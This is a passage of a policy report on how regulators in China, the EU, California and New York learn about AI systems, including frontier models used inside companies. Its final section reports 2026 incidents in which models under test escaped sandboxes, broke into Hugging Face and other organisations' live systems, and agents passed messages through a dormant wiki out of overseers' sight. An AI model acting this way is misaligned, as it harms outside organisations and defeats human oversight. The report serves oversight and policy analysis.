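The filings also seem to be a poor guide to how models change. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records one change to a filed service, although more than 1,100 services had filed by the end of August. Companies surely updated more than one model in those two months, but they may not have needed to report the updates, or the CAC may publish only certain changes. Companies do sometimes file new uses. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*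 (2026).

Sheehan and Du nevertheless see value in thin filings. Before the system existed, they write, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". A basic list showed them what information they were missing and gave them grounds for demanding more. The CAC demanded much more when generative AI arrived.

### What companies and the state can keep to themselves

Filing depends on a system's influence on the public, so a powerful system that the public never uses can stay outside it. Article 2 of the generative AI measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) exempts companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The draft did not explicitly exempt them. In *平衡与发展* (2023), the lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 welcomed the change because it eased the burden on developers and on firms that use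 AI to make their own staff more productive.

The exemption means that a company can train a model and use it internally for months before it has to file anything under the measures. If the company never releases the model, the CAC may never learn of it through these filings. It is less clear whether the exemption covers products sold to other businesses. Bit Wise reports hearing that regulators sometimes demand the second filing for these too.

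Much of the state's own AI is also outside the filing system. The rules cover internet information services and generative AI offered to the public, so they don't apply to a police force that uses facial recognition to search photographs or an office that uses AI to score benefit claims. Chinese agencies may report such systems to each other, but the filing system doesn't provide a public list of them.

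### Delays and political control

The main burden on companies is delay. The 2022 rules give regulators 30 working days to accept a complete algorithm filing, but repeated testing can delay a chatbot for much longer. There are no reliable figures on the delays, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. A company also can't formally fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. Bit Wise suggested that the process might lead some companies to concentrate on business customers or to launch abroad first.

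One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was also struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline model filings and lower companies' costs. The totals have risen quickly since then, though perhaps only because more companies applied.

The more serious drawback is that the filing system also enforces political control over content. The 2022 rules require recommendation services to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to promote suitable content on front pages and in lists of popular searches. The 2023 measures require chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values". Every insider Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content security was central to the tests, and companies must include their list of blocked keywords in the filing. To get a filing number, a company therefore has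 to show the regulator, before launch, that its chatbot will avoid forbidden subjects.

This also limits what the CAC learns. There is no official account of what the testers look for, but a test built around forbidden answers could easily miss a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The public can't catch what the tests miss, because it doesn't see the self-assessments or the test results. Sheehan and Du point out that the government alone decides what counts as a security risk.

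Another country could copy the filing numbers and app store checks without copying the political content tests. The risk lies mostly in officials' power to hold back a service until they are satisfied. A government that wanted only to know which services exist could automatically issue a number to any company that supplied the required information, and make app stores check for it. It would give up the chance to stop a dangerous service before launch, unless the law also named specific safety grounds for refusal and let companies appeal.

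## The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act, like China's filing rules, requires companies to register some AI systems before launch. The duty depends on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants, rather than on its influence over public opinion, as in China. Companies will register in a database, and the public will be able to read most of the entries. The database isn't running yet, and the law leaves it unclear whether the duty to register has begun.

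### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product rules cover AI that serves as a safety component in goods such as medical devices and toys, and these systems are not registered in the database. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

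The annex lists specific tasks in each area, so a tool that marks exams can be high-risk while the software that books the exam hall isn't. When the European Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

### Who registers, and what they enter

Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. *Article 49* requires providers and public bodies to register, and Annex VIII, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, lists what they must enter.

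| Who registers | When | Main contents of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Before selling it or putting it into service | Contact details, product name, purpose, data used and how the system works, countries where it is on sale, certificate if it needs one, declaration that it meets the Act's requirements, instructions |
| Provider that judges its listed system not high-risk | The same | Contact details, product name, purpose, the exemption it relies on |
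| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Before using it | Contact details, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of its impact assessments |

Private companies don't have to register the high-risk systems they use unless they act for a public body, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They may register them voluntarily. Readers of the database could therefore learn that a credit-scoring product exists without learning which banks use it. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies, go into national databases instead.

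The Act also says that a public body that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it and must tell the supplier. This gives providers a commercial reason to register if they sell to governments, much as Chinese developers need a filing number for the app stores, but not if they sell only to private employers, who don't have to check the database.

### The part the public can't read

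High-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement and migration are registered in a secure section of the database when police, border or asylum authorities use them. Only the European Commission and certain national supervisors can read this section. Its entries are also shorter, because providers leave out the data the system uses, how it works and its instructions for use, and the authorities using it leave out the summaries of their impact assessments.

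The database's secure section would hide the existence of a police system as well as its details, though there are good reasons to keep some police methods secret. The American public could eventually read about the face recognition app Mobile Fortify in an official list. A European equivalent would appear only in the secure section, so a city council or a journalist would still depend on leaks and records requests to learn about it.

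Providers that test high-risk systems in real conditions before launch must also register the tests. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, only the Commission and market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that check products on sale) can see these entries unless the provider agrees to publish them.

### Notices outside the database

Under Article 27, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. They describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what could go wrong and what they will do about it, and they send the results to the market surveillance authority. The authority could therefore learn about a bank's credit-scoring system even though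 the bank doesn't register it.

Under the GDPR, organisations can avoid prior consultation by deciding that their safeguards have reduced the risk, but they can't avoid this notice that way. They don't have to wait for an answer before they start using the system. They must update an assessment when they consider it out of date, though Article 27 doesn't expressly require them to send the new version. The 2026 amendment lets them reuse parts of a data protection assessment. It also requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to prepare a questionnaire for them.

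Article 5 requires more frequent notices from police who identify people in public places in real time, for example by comparing the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The Act bans such identification except to find particular victims or missing people, prevent a serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or find people suspected of certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, though in urgent cases approval can come afterwards. The police must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use, leaving out sensitive operational details.

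This would have given an overseer far more information than the New Orleans city council received. It might still miss some of what happened there, because the Act's definition of law enforcement covers only work done by the police or on their behalf. A private network that sends officers alerts without being asked could argue that it acts on its own behalf and so falls outside the definition.

Article 77 helps bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, see documents that the Act requires companies to keep. The 2026 amendment routes their requests through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or user where necessary. An equality body no longer has to work out which company holds a document, but it must rely on another authority to pass on its request. It keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

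### How a provider can exempt itself

A system on the Annex III list isn't automatically high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and is therefore exempt. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
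- It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's reliability or performance at work. The Commission's draft guidelines treat the exemption as narrow, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The provider of an AI agent has to judge the whole system and can't claim the exemption just because each step looks minor.

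The provider makes this judgement itself, and it has the same incentive to choose a lower risk classification that Dutch ministries had. To compensate, the Act requires the provider to write down its assessment, give it to national authorities on request and register the system anyway. Authorities that suspect a wrong classification can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They are supposed to use the database to look for such cases.

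### The attempt to drop registration for exempt systems

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would have ended registration for exempt systems but kept the written assessment. The Commission wanted to reduce the burden on companies whose AI does low-risk tasks in high-risk areas. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared it would create a loophole in enforcement, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

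The argument that registration would burden companies has some merit. A company that sells twenty small tools for schools would have to file twenty entries, even though it considers all of them harmless. If thousands of companies did the same, officials might also find it harder to spot the doubtful entries.

A company claiming the exemption has to write the assessment whether or not it registers, and copying a few facts from it into an online form should take little extra time. Without the entries, an authority could demand an assessment only from a company it already knew about. Companies with the weakest claims to the exemption would have benefited most from not having to register.

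The EU's data protection bodies objected to the proposal, and Paul, Weiss says this helped defeat it. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep the registration duty. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It also removes two of the nine items in the entry: a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and the countries where the system is on sale.

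These were poor choices if the aim was to preserve visibility. Only the summary explained the provider's reasoning, and each national authority could use the list of countries to see which entries concerned it. Providers must still name which of the four conditions they rely on, but an official can't learn from "preparatory task" what the system prepares.

The penalties for failing to register also vary with the type of system. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to register a high-risk system, but not for failing to register an exempt one. The penalty for failing to register an exempt system generally depends on national law. The AI Office can impose fines of up to the same maximum for any infringement, but only for systems it supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

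### When the duty starts

The amendment postponed the main high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't give registration a new date.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Limits on real-time biometric identification by police |
| 2 August 2026 | The registration duty, read literally, and the amended Article 77 |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Expected launch of the database |
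| 2 December 2027 | Classification rules, requirements and user duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The amendment postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. The registration duty is in Section 5, and the article that sets up the database is in a different chapter. Both therefore apply from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms the amendment did not change. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert concludes that the registration duty "formally remains applicable" from that date.

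However, Article 6, which determines which listed systems are high-risk and which are exempt, is in Section 1. From August 2026 to December 2027, the Act therefore requires providers to register categories of system before the rules defining those categories apply. A provider of a high-risk system must also supply a declaration that it meets requirements that aren't yet in force. The duty has probably begun legally, but it is hard to see how an authority could enforce it before December 2027. No court appears to have settled the point.

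In any case, providers have nowhere to register yet. *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reported that the Commission had delayed the database until the second half of 2027. *The View from Brussels # 27-2026* (2026), a newsletter from the internet industry association eco, puts the launch in the third quarter of 2027 and notes confusion about when companies should start registering. A launch at the start of that quarter would come almost eleven months after the literal starting date.

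The gap also affects police. Except in urgent cases, Article 5 requires them to register a real-time identification system before using it. If the article is read literally, police can't meet that condition until there is a working database.

The European Commission has a prototype of the database online. Its home page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes it as the official database but carries the label "POC", for proof of concept. In late August 2026 it held 23 systems, 18 providers and 22 deployments. Many are plainly test entries. The *Providers* page includes "High Risk Test CY", and an entry on the *High-risk AI systems* page lists "ABC" as the information the system uses. The *Deployments* page names The Hague's police as users of an education product called VisionAI 3000, which appears to be test data too. A coverage figure that counted these entries as real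 would be meaningless.

Even after December 2027, the database will not include many older systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. The provider has to judge whether an update is significant, and it can keep selling the same system to new customers. But older systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

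### A recruitment tool that claims the exemption

Suppose a company launches a recruitment tool in January 2028, after all the relevant rules have taken effect. The tool reads job applications and gives the employer a shortlist. Annex III covers software that filters applications, but the company decides that its tool only does preparatory work because a manager makes the final choice.

The exemption isn't available for this tool because it scores applicants on how well they are likely to do the job, which is profiling. Claiming the exemption would be reasonable if the tool only copied each applicant's qualifications into a table. The information the market surveillance authority can see depends on what the company registers.

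| Information | Registered as high-risk | Registered as exempt, 2024 text | Registered as exempt, amended text | Not registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, product and purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exemption condition claimed | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the exemption | Not applicable | Summary | On request | No |
| Countries where it is sold | Yes | Yes | No | No |
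| Data used and how it works | Yes | No | No | No |
| Public employers that use it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Private employers that use it | No | No | No | No |

If the tool has an entry under the amended text, an official can find it by searching for recruitment tools that claim the exemption. She reads that it produces shortlists and asks the company for its assessment. If the assessment mentions scores, she has grounds to investigate.

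The missing summary slows her work. Suppose 200 recruitment tools claim the exemption, and a short summary would have been enough to clear 150 of them. Under the 2024 text, she could have asked for only the other 50 assessments. Now she may need all 200. The simplification would then create more work for the 150 companies with good claims, because each would have to send a full document instead of a paragraph.

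If the company doesn't register, the official has no product name to search for and doesn't know whether the company has written an assessment. Complaints about the tool are also unlikely. Employers have to tell applicants about a high-risk system that helps to make decisions about them, but an employer who believes the company's claim that the tool isn't high-risk won't do so. The company also won't send the incident reports that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

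A company could also decide that its tool isn't on the Annex III list at all, perhaps by selling it as general office software and banning its use for recruitment in the terms of service. It would then see no reason to register or write an assessment. Under the draft guidelines, such a ban isn't enough to keep the product off the list if the company's marketing or examples make recruitment a foreseeable use. An authority can apply that test only to products it has found, so it would need to read advertisements for recruitment software and check whether each product has an entry in the database.

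## Advance notice of frontier AI models and of their use inside companies

The EU's database will list high-risk AI systems by their intended purpose. The most capable general-purpose models have no single purpose, so the AI Act requires their developers to report them based on the computing power used in training. The AI Office can receive this notice months before a model goes on sale, but it may never receive one for a model that a company builds only for its own staff.

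### The notice under Article 52

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In an older Q&A on the Act, the European Commission estimated that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk, but the Commission decides. By contrast, a company that exempts its recruitment tool from the high-risk rules can rely on its own judgement until an authority challenges it.

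An invented training run shows when the two weeks begin. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

The company plans to train for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, which will use about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. It therefore knows before training starts that the model will pass the threshold.

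| Date | Event | What the company owes the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Managers approve the 90-day run | The two weeks begin |
| 15 March | | Notice due |
| 1 April | Training starts | |
| 29 April | The run passes 10²⁵ operations | |
| 13 May | | Notice due if the company could not have known earlier |
| 30 June | Training ends | |
| 1 July | Staff start using the model | No new notice |
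| 1 November | The company releases the model | A report on the model, if it signed the EU's code of practice |

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* supports the March date, because in it the European Commission tells developers to notify "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". A company might object that it can't know this from a plan, because engineers sometimes stop a run early. That objection would be reasonable if the company expected the run to pass the threshold by 5%, but weak if it expected the run to reach three times the threshold.

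Computing power is a good trigger in that the company doesn't have to judge how dangerous its model is, and an inspector could check the reported count of operations against the number of chips and the days they ran. But the count is a poor guide to what a model can do. A developer with better methods may build a stronger model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations than a rival builds with 2 × 10²⁵.

In such cases, the Commission can itself designate a model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel's members are mostly academics, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The Commission can also designate a model that a developer should have reported but didn't. To use either power, it must first learn about the model some other way, such as from published test results or a complaint. Both are unlikely if nobody outside the company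 has used the model.

### No public list of notified models

Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No list appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Commission's page on the article, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, links to guidelines for developers but not to a list.

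The AI Office has been receiving information from developers since August 2025, so it probably knows of models that it hasn't named publicly. Outsiders know roughly how many models there should be, because the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above the threshold by June 2025. But they can't work out how well developers comply, because they don't know how many of those models' developers have notified the Office.

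A public list would also let customers check whether a developer had reported its model, as people in China can check a chatbot's filing number. Without a public list, a developer that doesn't report its model faces scrutiny only from the AI Office.

### Reports on each model

The notice establishes only that a model exists. Developers provide the details later, under a voluntary code of practice that they can follow to show they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

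Signatories to the Code of Practice's safety chapter write a framework explaining how they will assess and reduce risks across all their most capable models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says they must do this before release. When they put each model on the market, they send the AI Office a model report that describes the model, the risks they found and their safeguards, and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

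Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed report depends on market release. For a model in internal use, the AI Office mainly has the general framework. In the invented example, staff use the model for 123 days, from 1 July to 1 November, before a model report is due. The AI Office would know throughout that the model existed, but it might not know what staff were using it for or what the company's tests had found.

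A company that does not plan to sell its model may not have to send even the first notice. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. They note that the Act covers systems a company puts into service for its "own use", and that a separate research exemption applies only to AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development.

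Their reading seems right for a model that handles a company's customer accounts. It is harder to apply to a model that designs experiments for the company's next model, because that work is both research and part of the company's daily work. The boundary became a practical issue in October 2026, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts over whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

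### Why internal use is hard to see

A public model has a launch date that journalists report. Use inside a company may begin with a few engineers trying an early version while training continues, then spread gradually to other teams. Nobody has to announce anything, so it is hard to say when a legal deadline should start.

Models used inside a company also keep changing. Customers want stable versions because their products depend on them, but a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to other software whenever it likes. Suppose a model answers programmers' questions in July and has permission to start new training runs by September. It could then do far more damage without supervision. But a trigger based on training wouldn't detect the change, because the company hasn't trained a new model.

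When a model is used only inside a company, there are also no outside users to complain about it or independent researchers to test it. Kwon and Casper add that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which are built to comply with any request. A researcher who tests the public version may therefore learn little about the one that staff use.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that the companies that build the most advanced AI systems will be the first to use them. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading company benefits from keeping its best model away from competitors, perhaps for as long as the model is in use. The paper's two main concerns are loss of control over a system that secretly pursues its own goals, and a company gaining enough power to threaten democratic government.

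Stix and colleagues rest much of their case on forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who have reasons to make their products sound powerful, and they acknowledge how little outsiders know about present internal use. But their starting point is hard to dispute, since a company has to have a model before it can sell it. How long companies use models before releasing them, and what for, is an open question. There is some evidence that internal use is already substantial. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was generating about 90% of the company's code.

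Regulators in other industries start oversight before a product goes on sale. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power stations, and drug companies must submit their plans for clinical trials before the trials begin. Regulators may not need entirely new laws to do something similar for AI. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. A company facing a fine would probably argue that the word covers only those kinds of release.

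### Regular summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. The summaries are confidential, and a developer can propose another reasonable schedule for sending them. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

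California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send summaries. The company in the example would need about 289 days to reach California's threshold with the same chips. It would have to notify the AI Office about its 90-day run but would not have to report it to California.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar duty. Kwon and Casper compared the laws as they stood in January 2026.

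| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the overseer learns who the developers are | Notice of each model above the threshold | No registration | Developers must register |
| What it receives about internal use | Mainly the general framework | Summaries, normally every three months | Summaries every three months |
| Who decides whether a change matters | The developer | Not defined | Not defined |
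| Independent check of the summaries | Not applicable | None | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the same law | Not compared | Yes | No |

New York requires developers to register, so if a company sends no summary, a state official can check whether it is on the list of registered developers. Officials in California have no such list. However, registration identifies only the companies, so a registered developer could leave a system out of its summary without anyone noticing.

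California's protection for employees partly makes up for this, and the two laws would work better together than alone, because employees are the people most likely to know about a system missing from a summary.

Both laws also refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper found no definition of the term. A company could reasonably say that a trial by 20 engineers isn't extensive. That would be harder to argue for 2,000 engineers, but neither law specifies the point at which the company's duties begin.

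The Californian summary is also weak because it covers the company's own assessments, made using methods the company chose, and the state doesn't receive the underlying test results. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered.

A federal bill introduced in September 2025 is stricter in one respect, because it would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). But Kwon and Casper note that its enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system, so a company could avoid them by keeping the system in-house.

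### The case against wider duties

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A competitor could learn a lot from a description of an unreleased model and the work it does. A government office that collected such descriptions from every leading developer would also be an attractive target for foreign spies. Confidential filing, as in California, protects companies from competitors but not from a break-in. The overseer can reduce the danger by collecting only what it needs, such as which models are in use, what they have permission to do and what the tests found, and leaving out the weights and training methods.

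The cost to a developer is probably small compared with a training run costing tens of millions of euros. The overseer's costs are a more serious constraint. The AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If 15 developers each reported four internal changes a week, the unit would receive 60 reports a week, or more than 3,000 a year:

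15 × 4 × 52 = 3,120

Each member of the unit would have about 78 reports to read, on top of everything else the unit does.

A duty to assess every change before using it could also make the assessments worse. Engineers who want to try a new version quickly would be under pressure to rush the paperwork, and they would soon learn which phrases get a form approved. Companies might label more of their work as research to avoid the duty. They might also shorten internal trials, in which staff often find a model's faults before the public can encounter them.

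Periodic reports avoid much of this. If a report is due every three months regardless of what has happened, nobody has to decide which change was important enough to trigger it, and the company has time to do the tests properly. Fifteen developers would send 60 reports a year instead of 3,120. But a company could start using a system the day after one report and not mention it for three months, and the average delay would be about six weeks.

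A six-week delay may be acceptable for a system that drafts emails, but it is long for one that can start training runs or change the company's security settings. Regulators could keep the quarterly report for ordinary changes and require a brief notice within a few days when a new frontier model enters internal use or receives one of a few named permissions. A company would find it easier to tell whether a model can start a training run than whether its use is "extensive".

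### The AI Office's first requests for information

Before August 2026, the AI Office could ask developers questions but couldn't force them to answer. It relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, with mixed results. An official said in March that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, even the summary of training data that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

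The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

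*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Most were probably asked about copyright rather than safety, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received copyright requests and that "the most advanced" developers were also asked about security. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the developers, but said that some hadn't received a security request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

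The security requests covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the requests also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. That topic concerns what happens inside a company, but none of the reported topics amounts to asking for a list of every model in internal use.

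By then OpenAI and Anthropic had been identified as recipients. Constantin cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about that summer's security incidents, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer. The AI Office can also demand access to a model for testing. The office could easily decide where to send the copyright requests, because it could see which developers hadn't published the required form about their training data. It can't use a missing public form to identify companies with unreported internal models.

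The office has opened other channels that may help. One is for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules (European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026)), but they can't complain about a model they have never had access to. The office's whistleblower tool is more promising for learning about internal use, since an employee can report a system that no customer has seen.

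### When a company's own board doesn't know

Even a company's own board may learn about its AI from outsiders. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI when the company released ChatGPT in 2022. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the company had not informed the board in advance and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

Her account must be about the outside directors, because three of the company's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, were also on the board and presumably knew about the launch.

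OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that he was disappointed Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that concerns about product safety were not why the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, later wrote in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

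This may explain why managers saw no need to tell the board, but it doesn't contradict Toner. It also shows a limit of any duty tied to new models. ChatGPT put an existing model into a chat window that anyone could use, and within months it changed the whole industry. Article 52 wouldn't have required a new notice for that release, because the model wasn't new.

Later testimony supports Toner's broader complaint that Altman wasn't candid with the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a deposition in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He confirmed that he had written a memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". But he also testified that much of what he relied on came from another executive, Mira Murati, which makes the memo weaker evidence than a first-hand account.

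OpenAI had a formal procedure for approving some releases through the Deployment Safety Board, a safety committee it shared with Microsoft, its largest investor. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. When Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported this in June 2024, Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. After publication it confirmed that they had, and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

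The outside directors learned of the test by chance. According to Keach Hagey in *The Wall Street Journal* (2025), an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned the test, and asked whether they knew about it.

Hagey also reports that Altman told the board the safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the committee had approved only one. She could ask because Altman had mentioned the changes, whereas nobody had mentioned the test in India.

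## Two OpenAI incidents in 2026 and how regulators learned of them

In 2026, OpenAI told the European Commission about two incidents involving its models, whereas its outside directors had heard about the GPT-4 test in India by chance. In the spring, OpenAI research agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to each other. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The Commission learned of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in before the public did, but it won't say when it learned about the wiki. It isn't clear that the law required OpenAI to report either incident.

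### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It said an autonomous AI agent was responsible but that it didn't know which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. A regulator who read only the public notices would have known about the incident for five days without knowing which developer to question.

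| Date | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Models under test were reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but they decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team | The models' activity had caused an outage |
| 16 July | The public | An unidentified AI agent had broken into Hugging Face |
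| 20 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 20 or 21 July | The European Commission | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 21 July | The public | The same |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert appears in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which summarises the company's technical report.

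The date on which OpenAI told the Commission about its incident is inferred. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that an official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". OpenAI connected its models to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced this the next day. If the official was right, OpenAI must have told the Commission after making the connection and before announcing it.

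OpenAI reported quickly once it understood what had happened, but that was about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs. The managers who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Similarly, the Canadian police staff who dealt with the Privacy Commissioner didn't know that officers elsewhere in the force were using Clearview.

OpenAI's announcement also led to the discovery of older incidents at its competitor Anthropic. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its models had got into the live systems of three outside organisations, according to TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026). Anthropic also briefed the Commission, but the earliest incident, in April, had apparently gone unreported for about three months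 because Anthropic hadn't looked for such incidents.

### Who knew about the wiki

| Date | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Some weeks before 4 September | OpenAI's leadership | Its agents had used the wiki |
| Early September | The public | Outside researchers had found the agents' posts |
| 5 September | The public | OpenAI confirmed its role |
| Unknown, but by 7 September | The European Commission | OpenAI filed an incident report |
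| 7 September | The public | The Commission had a report |

Gizmodo names the four outside researchers who made the discovery: Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They found roughly 18,000 posts, which the agents had written over two months.

Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face case, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The same article says a spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. None of the published accounts explains how the leaders found out.

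OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. It regarded the wiki as similar to examples it had already published, while it handled Hugging Face as a security incident. Only the Hugging Face incident had security consequences for another company. But OpenAI itself decided how to classify the two incidents, and its choice affected how soon outsiders heard about them.

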